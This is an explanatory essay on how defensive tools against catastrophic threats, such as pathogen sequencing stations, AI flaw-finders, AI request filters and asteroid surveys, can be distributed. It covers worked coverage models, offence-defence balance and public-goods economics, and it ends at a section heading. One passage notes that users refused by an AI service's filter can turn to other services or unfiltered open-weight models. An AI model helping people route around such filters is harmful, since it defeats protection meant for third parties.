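# Distributing defensive technology: how tools for detecting and countering catastrophic threats can be spread widely and safely

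## What defensive technology is and why spreading it is a separate problem

Defensive technology is any tool whose main effect is to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a vaccine or a smoke alarm. Some newer tools address threats on a much larger scale. For instance, software can check orders for synthetic DNA to stop customers from simply buying the genes of a dangerous virus. Getting such a tool to the people who need it is a separate problem from inventing it, with its own costs and ways of failing. Even after a vaccine has passed every trial, factories have to make it, health services have to buy it and people have to take it before it can protect the public.

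### Three examples

A sequencing station is a laboratory that looks for pathogens (microbes that cause disease) before doctors notice an outbreak. Staff collect samples where many people leave traces, such as a sewage works or an airport, extract all the genetic material and run it through a machine that reads millions of short fragments. Software then compares the fragments with databases of known organisms. It raises an alarm if it finds a close match with a dangerous virus, or if an unknown sequence makes up a growing share of the samples from week to week, as happens early in an epidemic. Unlike an ordinary laboratory test, which finds only the microbe it was designed to detect, a station can find one that nobody has seen before.

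An AI system that finds software flaws reads a program's code, picks out places where an odd input might make the program misbehave, and tries such inputs until one works. Google's Big Sleep searches in this way for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry source for the claim that Big Sleep foiled an attempt to exploit such a flaw in 2025.

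A request filter screens users' requests to an AI model. It is usually a smaller model trained on examples to tell dangerous requests, such as those for help growing a pathogen, from harmless ones. The filter scores each request, and if the score is above the company's limit, the service declines to answer or passes the exchange to a human reviewer. Lowering the limit stops more dangerous requests but also locks out more legitimate biologists.

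### The basic terms

Researchers also use "defensive technology" in a narrower sense. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg uses the term only for tools that lower the danger from another technology without changing it, as seat belts do for cars. He calls a tool that modifies the dangerous thing itself, such as carbon capture on a power plant, a safety technology. His third category is substitutes, which provide the same benefit at less risk. Bengio and colleagues define defensive technology in the same narrow way. By this definition, a filter inside an AI service is a safety technology, while a sequencing station is a defensive one. The distinction helps in deciding what to invent but matters little for distribution, since both kinds of tool work only where somebody runs them.

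A tool whose main effect is protective can still be dual-use, meaning useful for both defense and attack. The flaw-finder is the clearest example, because a report that tells a software maintainer what to repair also tells an attacker where to strike. A sequencing station, by contrast, gives an attacker very little. Sometimes nobody can tell in advance whether a technology will mainly help defenders or attackers. Sandberg recalls Pyotr Ufimtsev, who worked in the Soviet Union in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, American engineers translated his book, and it contributed to the US stealth bomber. Even so, Sandberg thinks such forecasts are easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology, when improvements come in small steps, or when the technology spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

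Uplift is how much a dual-use tool raises an attacker's chance of success. Researchers estimate it with an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the help of an AI model and another attempts it with, for example, only the internet. Suppose that 4 of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 10 of 100 complete it with the internet and the model. The uplift is six percentage points, or a factor of 2.5. The result depends on the baseline. If novices could already reach 10 in 100 with a model that is free to download, a new model with the same score adds no uplift. Bengio and colleagues call the risk added beyond the baseline the marginal risk.

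An existential threat is one that could cause human extinction or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of humanity's potential, a definition that follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk*. His earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) considers a case in which a hate group or a lone individual releases microscopic self-replicating machines that destroy the biosphere. A genetically engineered pandemic is a more conventional candidate. Most defensive tools are used mainly against much smaller harms. Bostrom thinks this is no objection to them, because the measures that contain limited epidemics, such as monitoring, stockpiles and rehearsed quarantines, would also lower the risk from the worst ones. This argument is strong for equipment that serves both purposes, but weaker where the worst case comes from an adversary who has studied the defence and designed around it.

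Coverage is the share of possible targets that have a working defensive tool. It can be much lower than availability. Suppose a company publishes a patch, a small correction to a program that runs on 100,000 machines. Anyone can download it from the first day, so availability is complete. If the owners of 70% of the machines hear of the patch, 60% of those install it, and 90% of installations succeed, coverage is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 38%. Improving the patch so that every installation succeeds would raise coverage to 42%. Getting 90% of the owners who hear of it to install it would raise coverage to 57%. In this invented example, almost all the remaining protection would come from informing more owners and getting more of them to install the patch, rather than from improving it.

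How much coverage is enough depends on the threat. If each infected person would infect R others without protection, and a share c of the population is fully protected, each case leads to R × (1 − c) new ones. The outbreak shrinks once c exceeds 1 − 1/R. For a disease with an R of 2.5, that threshold is 60%, and the unprotected 40% benefit too. Computer networks don't get this indirect protection, because an intruder needs only one weak machine to get in. A firm that has patched 95% of its computers may be about as exposed as before.

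### What "distributed" means for different defences

A detection tool is distributed when its alarms reach the people who can act on them. Not every town needs a sequencing station, as long as an outbreak anywhere would soon show up in some station's samples and the news would travel quickly. If infections double every three days, a station that can detect a virus when one person in 10,000 carries it will detect it about ten days earlier than a station that needs one in 1,000, since a tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings. If a health ministry then keeps the result to itself for ten days, everyone else loses that advantage, even though the instrument worked.

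Responding to a threat requires supplies within reach, such as vaccines, antibiotics, protective masks, and offline backups that let an organisation rebuild its systems after a cyberattack without paying a ransom. Here distribution means keeping a stock of equipment and having the staff and transport to get it to people in time, which for a vaccine means before they are infected.

Patches, clean indoor air and identity checks at login reduce vulnerability before an attack. Such a defence is distributed when it is in place everywhere an attack could land, and its great advantage is that nobody has to do anything at the moment of attack. The flaw-finder contributes indirectly, because it produces the knowledge that somebody else uses to make a patch. The request filter both detects a dangerous request and, by blocking it, closes one route to an attack on third parties. For that to work, every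 model that could give the same help needs such a filter. A user whom one service turns away can try another, or can run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, without any filter.

Bengio and colleagues classify defensive measures differently, by whether they resist a shock, absorb it, help society recover from it or adapt society to the next one. DNA screening falls under resistance, early-detection networks under absorption and medical stockpiles under recovery, while adaptation mostly involves rules and institutions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) considers what to do once a dangerous AI capability has spread, and distinguishes between avoiding its harmful use, blocking the harm that such use would cause, and remedying the damage afterwards. There is little evidence that any of these measures work where AI is the source of the danger. Bengio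 and colleagues describe current efforts as uneven and largely untested, so widespread use of a measure would not by itself prove that people are safer.

### From inventing defences first to getting them into use

People have long wanted to spread protective knowledge. Sandberg begins his account with the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They developed and taught techniques for defending cities and went to help towns under siege, aiming to make aggressive war impractical.

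The modern idea is called differential technological development. Later writers, including Sandberg, often credit it to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but as Nielsen (2024) points out, the term comes from his 2002 paper. Bostrom argues there that a feasible and commercially attractive technology is probably impossible to stop, and that with something like a self-replicating machine, a single breach of a ban could leave no chance to recover. But people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He concludes that they should slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology this means speeding up work on vaccines, sensors and diagnostics while delaying the development and spread of biological weapons.

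Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into guidance for governments and philanthropic funders. They ask when somebody can both foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg gives another reason for optimism. When any one of many actors can take a harmful action, sooner or later one of them will misjudge and take it. By the same logic, one funder who judges rightly is enough to get a protective tool built, even if all the others turn it down.

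That argument covers only invention. One willing funder can pay for a patch, but the owners of 100,000 machines have to install it, unless the maker can update them all remotely. Bostrom implied this distinction in his 2002 paper, where he wanted defences to be deployed before many independent powers had the means of attack. Sandberg also lists ease of spreading among the conditions for success.

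Sandberg also gives the historical example of permissive action links, coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working without authorisation, which began to reduce the risk of misuse in the 1960s. The locks were mandatory, but the armed forces resented them, and for many years installation lagged far behind the order. Adoption was slow even under very favourable conditions, with a handful of owners under military discipline, a direct command, and a danger that everybody understood. Sandberg adds that officers may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. If they did, the case also shows why coverage has to mean working locks, since a count of installed locks would have overstated the protection.

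Recent work on AI focuses on the same concern. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes differential access, which means shaping who can use a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. It notes that many defenders lack the money and expertise to use AI security tools even where these are available. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) examines "trailing-edge organisations", firms whose spending on security does not follow the risk they face. Whether AI favours attack or defence in general matters little for these firms, because inertia and old code limit how much any new tool can help them. Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) builds on differential development with a programme of defensive acceleration, which favours protective tools that do not give central authorities more power.

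Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, classified the works cited in 16 survey articles on the security of AI systems and found 644 distinct papers on attacks and 518 on defences. The count depends heavily on which topics the surveys covered, but 518 papers is hardly a shortage of ideas. Zhang's explanation for the lack of usable protection is that a university laboratory can show that an attack works, while making a system robust often means re-engineering products already in service, which universities are badly placed to do. Zhang also concedes that companies may run defences they never publish, so the gap in real protection could be smaller than the literature suggests. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) would make some of that unpublished work visible, since one of its 16 indicators is whether an AI company develops,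 deploys or shares defensive tools beyond its own products.

Several steps separate a working tool from a protected population. Somebody has to judge whether wide access would prevent more harm than it enables, and somebody has to pay, often with no prospect of profit. If the tool is safe to share, its makers can publish it for anyone to copy and improve. If it is dual-use, they may prefer vetted access, which means giving it only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. This restriction gives defenders a head start, which they have to use before attackers get something similar.

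To use the time a flaw-finder gives them, defenders have to turn its findings into fixes that machines actually run, since a list of flaws by itself only adds to a maintainer's workload. The tool or its benefits then have to reach under-resourced defenders, such as a small water utility with no security staff. Monitoring needs a different kind of cooperation, because stations detect more when they divide the work and share their warnings. Pathogens and malicious software spread across borders, so defences have to as well, sometimes into countries that the maker's government regards as rivals.

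## When wide access reduces harm and when it increases it

Releasing a tool to everyone gives it to attackers and defenders at once, so whether to release it depends on which group gains more. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) studied this question for published research. Their paper followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing AI model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in stages because it feared mass-produced fake news. Critics used two arguments from computer security, that attackers would build such a model anyway and that defenders had to study the threat to counter it. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version to show that withholding it was futile.

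Shevlane and Dafoe accept these arguments in the case of software flaws, where several conditions favour openness. A software maker can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the same flaw on their own. Other fields may lack some or all of these conditions.

### Five conditions and where they fail

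Wide release tends to reduce harm when the tool adds little to what attackers can do, when they could get the same thing anyway, when defenders can act on it, when the protection still works against someone who fully understands it, and when people can undo the damage from a misjudgement.

Uranium enrichment research fails the test of low uplift. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that if scientists had published it in the 1960s, countries such as India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities but no better able to protect their own. Civil defence depends on knowing things like the size of the blast and the danger of fallout, which have little to do with how to make the bomb.

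Uplift also depends on who the attackers are. Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but unable to discover it themselves, a group Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what is released. A research paper mostly helps skilled groups that lacked one idea, while working code helps less skilled ones. The trained parameters of an AI model help people who could not afford to train it. A laboratory can therefore publish its findings while withholding the parts that would help novices most.

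The GPT-2 critics relied on the second condition, that attackers could get the same thing anyway. A state that runs disinformation campaigns may well employ people who can rebuild a language model, but many smaller groups do not, and their misuse counts too. Researchers also often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would rule out this argument, because every laboratory can make it, and have each researcher choose the policy they would want the whole field to follow. Their rule is sound if the field does follow it, but a laboratory that holds back alone while its rivals publish prevents little misuse and deprives defenders of its help. In AI, what attackers can get elsewhere also changes over time, as open-weight models catch up with restricted ones.

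Defenders could do very little with a 2003 discovery about locks. A researcher showed how to work out the master key of a large building from one ordinary key, and acknowledged that no simple and complete remedy existed short of giving up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. A fix would have required manual work on every building, which made it too costly to spread. In other cases, too, nobody has a cheap fix. A drone can approach many points on an oil facility along countless paths, so nobody can simply block its way. Criminals have also used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which is useful and hard to change.

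A minefield protects only while its layout is secret. The legal scholar Peter Swire, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe draw on, contrasts it with open-source software, where programmers who read the published code find and repair its flaws. An army has little to learn from outsiders by publishing the positions of its mines. Some detection software also depends on secrecy, because an attacker with a copy can practise against it.

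An engineered virus most clearly fails the last condition. An epidemic can't be undone the way a server can be restored from a backup, and researchers still have no vaccine for some viruses, including HIV. When damage is permanent, the people who decide on release can't rely on learning from a first mistake. Some damage in computing is permanent too, since restoring a server doesn't undo the theft of its files.

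Most tools meet some of these conditions and fail others, and Shevlane and Dafoe don't say how much weight each condition should get. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in "a significant fraction of cases", and would do so more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are on average harder to fix than software. They still expect some remedy to exist in many cases. Their analysis covers deliberate misuse and leaves out the ordinary benefits of open science, so publishing may still be worthwhile even when it harms security.

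### A simple model of the trade-off

A small model shows how the conditions trade off against each other. Suppose attackers cause 100 units of harm a year before the release. Attackers responsible for a share f of that harm lack the tool and could not get it elsewhere. The tool raises the harm they do by a fraction u, so the total rises to 100 × (1 + fu). Meanwhile a share c of the targets, the coverage, uses the tool for protection, which stops a share e of the harm aimed at them. Release lowers total harm when

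(1 + fu)(1 − ec) < 1

If f = 0.4, u = 0.5 and e = 0.6, harm rises by 20% before any protection, since 1 + fu = 1.2. Coverage has to exceed fu / [e(1 + fu)], which is 0.2 / 0.72, or about 28%, for the tool to reduce harm overall. With the same tool and attackers, harm rises by 9% at 15% coverage but falls by 16% at 50%, because more defenders use the tool.

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for a real tool. The break-even coverage is sensitive to all of them. If the protection stops only 30% of the harm instead of 60%, release needs 56% coverage to break even. If the protection still stops 60% but the uplift is twice as large, release needs 48%. Once the uplift u passes 3.75, even complete coverage can't make up for the extra harm.

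Several of the model's assumptions matter as much as the numbers. The model counts attackers by the harm they do, so if those who lack the tool are mostly amateurs responsible for a tenth of the harm, the threshold drops to about 8%. But it leaves out people who have never attacked anyone and might start because the tool is easy to use. It treats e as fixed, although attackers who study a protection usually get better at evading it. It also spreads harm evenly over the targets, so covering a hospital network counts the same as covering a hobbyist's website of the same size.

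The model also omits timing. Attackers can use a released tool on the first day, while defenders take months to adopt it. If coverage climbs steadily from zero to 50% over a year, harm stays above its old level for more than six months, and total harm for the year is 2% higher than it would have been without the release. Another six weeks at 50% coverage would offset that increase. This delay is acceptable for credit card theft, but not if the harm in the first months could include a catastrophe that later gains can't make up for.

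The comparison so far is between open release and no tool at all, but the makers may do better by giving the tool only to vetted defenders. If none of it leaks and coverage reaches 15%, harm falls by 9%. An open release of the same tool would have to reach about 40% coverage to reduce harm by more. Low coverage is therefore a reason to restrict the tool only if restriction doesn't lower coverage further.

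Finally, the model multiplies an existing amount of harm. Any multiple of zero is zero, so the model fails for a tool that enables an attack nobody could carry out before. For such tools, analysts have to compare the chances directly, as Sagan and Ostro did for asteroids.

### When blocked attackers go elsewhere

In the model, an attacker who is blocked at a protected target gives up. In practice, the attacker often tries somebody else, which is called displacement. If half of the blocked attacks move to unprotected targets and succeed there, the condition becomes (1 + fu)(1 − ec/2) < 1, and the coverage needed to break even doubles from 28% to 56%.

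| Coverage | Change in harm, no displacement | Change in harm, half of blocked attacks move |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +20% | +20% |
| 15% | +9% | +15% |
| 50% | −16% | +2% |
| 75% | −34% | −7% |

At 50% coverage, a release that lowered harm by 16% raises it by 2% instead. The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. Before the release, each half of the targets suffered 50 units. Afterwards, the protected half suffers 24 and the unprotected half 78. The release has moved harm from the protected to the unprotected, who are often the ones with the least money.

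Whether protecting some targets shifts attacks to others depends on what the attackers want. A ransomware gang will take money from any firm that pays, so it moves on from a difficult victim. A spy who needs one ministry's files can't get them elsewhere, so protecting that ministry stops some attempts without diverting them. Protection can also benefit people who don't have it, as vaccination does, so a tool against a contagious disease can succeed at a level of coverage that would be too low against criminals choosing among victims.

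### How the balance moves as both sides invest

Displacement is one reason a partly finished defence can be much weaker than the size of its gaps suggests. Military scholars have studied this as the offence-defence balance, meaning how easily attackers succeed relative to what defenders must spend to stop them. It is often expressed as a ratio, so if an attacker needs $3 million to defeat a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1.

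*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) points out that a single ratio assumes that if $3 million of attack just defeats $1 million of defence, $6 million would just defeat $2 million. That assumption often fails. Half a border wall gives much less than half the protection of a whole one, because attackers can walk around the end. France did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of forts, to cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army exploited the gap in the Second World War. If both sides had spent twice as much, the defence would plausibly have done better.

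They therefore use a function F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests A and the defender D. They then hold the ratio of A to D fixed and let both grow. Their model of software flaws shows what happens. A program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random and independently. Any flaw that both find is useless to the attacker, because the defender repairs it, so the attacker's expected number of usable secret flaws is

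A × (N − D) / N

for A and D up to N. Let N be 10 and let both sides find equally many. With one discovery each, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. With five each, the number rises to 2.5. With eight each it falls to 1.6, and with ten each it is zero, because the defender has found everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

This pattern means that releasing a mediocre dual-use tool to everyone can be worse than releasing an excellent one or none at all. A tool that raises the number of flaws each side finds from one to five nearly triples the number the attacker can use. A better tool that raises it to ten leaves the attacker with no usable flaws.

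Real programs differ from this one in ways that can favour either side. If both sides use the same tool, they tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. But the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find, so defensive searching has little effect. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the best available data, though inconclusive, support him. His argument fits the early part of their curve, where each side has found only a small share of the flaws. The model also adds no new flaws during the search, and it counts a flaw as closed once the defender knows about it. In practice, a defender who finds all ten flaws but gets the fixes onto only 38% of machines leaves the other 62% open to an attacker who found any of them.

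Garfinkel and Dafoe list four properties that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point has to withstand attack, the defender has to be able to defend every point given enough money, the attacker has to be able to find gaps until then, and the attack as a whole has to fail if it fails at every point. The Normandy landings of 1944 are an example from the middle of the curve. The Allies misled the German army about where they would land, so it spread its troops thinly. If both sides had had far larger forces, the Germans could have held every plausible beach, and if both had had far smaller ones, the Allies could not have landed enough men to achieve their aims.

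Missile defence lacks one of the four properties. A ship that fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, with a 50% chance of hitting it, lets through about five missiles out of ten and about fifty out of a hundred. When both sides spend more, more missiles get through, so matching the attacker step by step doesn't protect the ship. Nor can the ship fire a solid wall of interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. A widely shared technology that lowers the cost of missiles and interceptors equally therefore favours the attacker at every scale.

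A shift towards defence may not make everyone safer at every stage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare best when defence is much easier. They fare worst when attack has a middling advantage, because they pay for large armies and then fight large wars. When attack is very easy, wars are likely but shorter and cheaper. The result applies to rival states that can deter each other, and it carries over poorly to criminals or terrorists.

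### AI and the balance in cyberspace

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 claims by other scholars about the character of cyber conflict, then considered how better AI would change each. He lists 44 possible effects. Eleven concern changes to the digital world itself, ten the hardening of systems, eight the conduct of an attack, four who can attack and whether anyone can identify them, and eleven the strategy of states. He concludes that there is "no single answer" to whether AI favours offence or defence.

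Many of these factors can help either attackers or defenders. AI can write more secure or less secure code. It can repair old programs that no human has time to read, but it also produces more software to protect. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, this adds flaws while the search for them is still going on. If a few AI systems write most programs, the same mistake may appear in many of them, although developers could instruct the systems to vary their work. Attackers may need to run their AI on a victim's machine without being noticed, while defenders can give theirs as much computing power as they like.

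Widely available attack tools would let terrorists and other novices do what once required experts, but they would also let defenders test their own systems before an attacker does. According to Lohn, which effect is larger depends on whether defences harden faster than attackers improve. He doubts that writing patches faster will decide the outcome, because organisations have usually taken much longer to install a patch than its maker took to write it. AI that tests updates and predicts what they might break could therefore help defenders more than AI that writes them.

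Lohn calls his judgements preliminary, and they rest on reasoning about how AI might develop, without measurements. They also can't be combined into a score, because the sizes of the forty-four effects are unknown. The list is more useful as a guide to which defences to promote. Someone deciding whether to release a particular tool has to estimate its effects on its likely users, and an overall verdict on AI and cyberspace would not provide those estimates.

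### The hard case of asteroid deflection

Sagan and Ostro (1994) argued in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions* that technology for deflecting asteroids could be more dangerous than the asteroids themselves, because it could also be used to steer one toward Earth. The danger of misuse remains even though asteroids seem ideal for a shared defence, since an impact threatens everyone and is not caused by people.

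They welcomed the detection half. A proposed survey called Spaceguard would have used six telescopes around the world to find more than 95% of the dangerous asteroids at least a kilometre across, within 30 years and for about $300 million. The impact of an object about 1.5 kilometres across would probably kill more than a billion people. Such impacts happen once in several hundred thousand years, so the chance of one in the next century is about one in a few thousand. The survey was cheap, and every country could use the resulting list of orbits to check whether it was in danger.

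Deflection is different because the same method can push an asteroid away from Earth or towards it. They considered setting off several nuclear explosions near an asteroid, each nudging it a little. They judged that steering a harmless asteroid into Earth this way would be harder than deflecting a dangerous one, but not by orders of magnitude. With colleagues, they calculated that an asteroid called 1991 OA could be steered into Earth in 2070 with explosions totalling about 60 megatons, roughly the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. They knew of no other way a small number of nuclear weapons could destroy global civilisation.

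Detecting asteroids becomes riskier once someone can deflect them, because they could also steer one into Earth. Astronomers then knew of about 100 asteroids of that size, and perhaps one of these a century would pass close enough to be steered. If all of the estimated 2,000 were listed, a suitable one would pass about every five years. An open list also helps the world notice if an asteroid changes course. Sharing the list is therefore safe while nobody can deflect asteroids, and after that the value of sharing it depends on how many countries keep watching.

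Sagan and Ostro proposed waiting to build an asteroid deflection system until a survey found a real threat. The survey would give decades of warning or more, enough time to build the system, probably with safer and cheaper technology. If the natural risk is 1 in 5,000 per century and, for illustration, the survey gives enough warning nine times in ten, then having a system ready in advance helps only in the tenth case, or about 1 in 50,000 per century. If the chance that a dictator, a fanatic or a careless crew would misuse the system is higher than that, building it early makes an impact more likely. According to Nautilus' *Should we really be messing with asteroid orbits*, Sagan put the odds of needing deflection in any 50 years at about 1 in 10,000 and thought misuse was almost certainly more likely.

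They saw no good way to distribute the technology. They considered it "wildly unrealistic" to give it to many nations so that each could check the others, or to give it only to the United Nations. Their advice is weakest for comets from the outer solar system, which may arrive with only months of warning. They replied that a defence against such comets was beyond the world's means and would create new dangers.

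Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives the main reply, which is that an asteroid is a poor weapon. It takes months or longer to arrive, everyone can see it coming, it works only once, and it may destroy the attacker too. Deflecting it takes less effort than aiming it, because the attacker has to hit a small target while the defender only has to make it miss. Anyone who wants to kill indiscriminately would find a biological weapon much cheaper. A state able to steer an asteroid probably has a nuclear arsenal already and would gain little.

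These points make deliberate use by a government look very unlikely. They are weaker against the original comparison, because even a very unlikely event can be more likely than 1 in 50,000 per century, and a system kept ready for use could also be stolen or set off by accident. The defender's advantage also holds only if the potential victims have deflection technology, which requires the wide distribution that Sagan and Ostro thought unrealistic. Founders Pledge concedes that the danger could grow if people settle other parts of the solar system, since a colony on Mars would not suffer from an impact on Earth.

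Governments have meanwhile begun to test a milder method. In September 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a body about 150 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid, and shortened its orbit of nearly twelve hours by 33 minutes. The European Space Agency's Hera probe later reached Dimorphos to measure the effect, and its team presented the first findings on 25 November 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* (2026). Steering a kilometre-wide asteroid would be much harder, and Sagan and Ostro had set such collisions aside partly because they doubted the push would be strong enough. To address remaining worries about misuse, Founders Pledge suggests that countries planning a deflection share its exact path with other spacefaring states. Observers could then tell a rescue from an attack early enough to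 respond, without anyone handing over the technology.

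## Why protection is undersupplied and who can pay for it

The asteroid survey that Sagan and Ostro supported would have helped protect everyone on Earth, but no company would have built it as a business, because the company could not have charged the people the survey protected. Many defensive tools that are safe to release have a similar problem. They are worth more than they cost, but whoever would have to pay for them would get only a small part of the benefit.

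Suppose a flu vaccine costs $30 and saves the person who takes it $20 in expected illness and lost work. It also saves $25 for the people they would have infected. The vaccine is worth $45 in all, but a buyer who counts only their own gain will decline it. Economists call the $25 an externality, a benefit or harm that falls on somebody outside the transaction. A firm that secures its computers creates the same kind of benefit for its suppliers and customers.

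Rare catastrophes widen the gap, because the owner of a dangerous facility can't lose more than they own. A laboratory worth $10 million might have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that does $1 billion of harm. Society's expected loss is $1 million a year, but the owners' is only $10,000. A safeguard that removes the risk for $100,000 a year would save society ten times its price, but would save the owners only a tenth of it. A law requiring the laboratory to insure the full billion would help, but no insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Because catastrophes are rare, a buyer may also run a detector for thirty years without learning whether it works, so a useless cheap one can outsell a good one.

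The most exposed buyers are often the poorest. In 2007 the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis, was every year killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries. The vaccine then in use covered the strains common in rich countries.

### Whose effort counts

The size of the shortfall depends on how separate efforts combine. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three rules. Under the summation rule, protection equals the total of all contributions. Under the weakest-link rule it equals the smallest contribution, and under the best-shot rule it equals the largest.

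A dyke around an island follows the weakest-link rule, because the sea comes in at the lowest stretch. Slowing an epidemic through vaccination roughly follows the summation rule, since each vaccinated person reduces the chances of transmission. Inventing the vaccine is a best-shot problem, because one team's success is enough for everybody.

To compare them, suppose ten countries would each gain 10 from full protection, which costs 30 in total. If one country has to pay the whole 30 for an invention, it loses 20, so each waits for another to do it. If every 3 spent yields a benefit of 1 to each of the ten countries, a contributor loses 2 for every 3 it spends, so again nobody pays. But if each country has to spend 3 on its own stretch of dyke, and the dyke holds only if all ten do, then each spends 3 to gain 10. A country that doesn't pay is flooded too, so each will pay as long as it expects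 the other nine to.

Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision is considerably milder under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and worse under the best-shot rule. He thought this helped explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the prediction with volunteers and found the same order. But the volunteers chose in turn and could see earlier players' choices, while real defenders often have to guess what others have done.

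The three rules call for different ways of distributing money. For a dyke, all the money should go to the lowest stretch, and if the owner there is too poor to build, the neighbours gain by paying. For vaccination, money should go wherever protecting one more person costs least. For an invention, ten small grants may achieve less than one large grant to the team most likely to succeed. Many tools fall under different rules at different stages. A vaccine needs one large payment to develop and then millions of small ones to reach people.

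### The two-firm example

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies protection that each party buys separately but that a careless partner can undermine. Its main example is airline security. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 came from Malta in a bag that nobody inspected when it changed planes at Frankfurt and London.

The same thing can happen to two firms with linked computers. Suppose a breach costs a firm 100, and an unprotected firm has a 0.2 chance of a direct breach each year. Protection removes that risk. But an unprotected firm also has a 0.1 chance of passing a breach to its partner. The partner's own protection doesn't stop this, because its computers trust the other firm's. A second breach in the same year does no further damage.

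If the partner is protected, protection saves a firm 0.2 × 100 = 20, so it is worth buying at any cost below 20. If the partner is unprotected, a firm without protection expects to lose 20 from direct breaches and 0.8 × 0.1 × 100 = 8 through its partner, or 28 in all. With protection it still expects to lose 10 through the partner, so protection saves only 18. The saving is smaller because in one year in ten the firm would have paid for protection and suffered a breach anyway.

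Now let protection cost 19. Each firm's expected yearly cost, including the price of protection, is as follows.

| | Firm B protects | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A protects** | A: 19, B: 19 | A: 29, B: 20 |
| **Firm A does not** | A: 20, B: 29 | A: 28, B: 28 |

If both firms protect, a firm that stops raises its own cost from 19 to 20. If neither protects, a firm that starts alone raises its own cost from 28 to 29. Both outcomes are therefore Nash equilibria, meaning that neither firm can lower its cost by changing only its own choice. The firms can remain unprotected at a combined cost of 56, even though the combined cost would be 38 if both protected.

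A small subsidy to one firm can lead both to buy protection. If a funder gives firm A 1.50, protection costs A 17.50, which is below 18, so A buys it whatever B does. B now has a protected partner and buys protection at 19 to avoid losing 20. Any subsidy above 1 has this effect. The subsidy may be needed only once, since neither firm has a reason to drop protection after the payments end. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) extends the result to larger groups and shows that the smallest set of members whose protection brings in everyone else is also the cheapest set to pay for.

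This cheap solution works only in a narrow range of costs. If protection costs 25, neither firm would buy it even if the other did, although both would prefer paying 25 to losing 28. To get both to buy it, a funder would have to pay one firm more than 7 and the other more than 5 every year.

Costs may also differ. Suppose protection costs firm A 17 but firm B 25, because B has few resources and no specialist staff. A will protect itself but B will not, so A will keep losing 10 a year through B. A subsidy of slightly more than 5 a year would persuade B to protect itself, and A would come out ahead even if it paid the full amount.

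Protection is harder to spread in larger networks. When every unprotected member can infect all the others, protection is worth only 20 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ to a firm if none of the other n − 1 firms has it. That is 7.7 with ten firms and about 0.1 with fifty. If protection costs 19, a firm in a network of ten will buy it unaided only if the other nine already have it. A funder could sign firms up one at a time and pay each just enough to join, given who has already joined. The payments would start at about 11 and fall to 1, totaling about 61 for the first nine firms, while the ten firms' combined cost would fall from 690 a year to 190. The calculation assumes that the funder can check that members are protected.

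For contagious diseases, by contrast, people have less reason to get vaccinated when everyone around them already is, as Kunreuther and Heal point out. Subsidising the first few vaccinations therefore doesn't persuade others to get vaccinated, and may lead them to wait. A funder has to keep paying until coverage is high enough, or a government has to require the vaccine.

Insurance and liability could in principle deal with the spillover without public money. An ordinary insurer pays for its own client's losses whoever caused them, so it has little reason to reward a client for protecting others. A single insurer covering both firms would have a reason to require both to protect themselves. If the law made each firm pay for the harm it passed on, protection would be worth 30 instead of 20 to a firm with a protected partner. But liability requires proof of where the harm came from, and after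 Lockerbie investigators took many months to establish that.

### Grants, purchase commitments, subsidies and mandates

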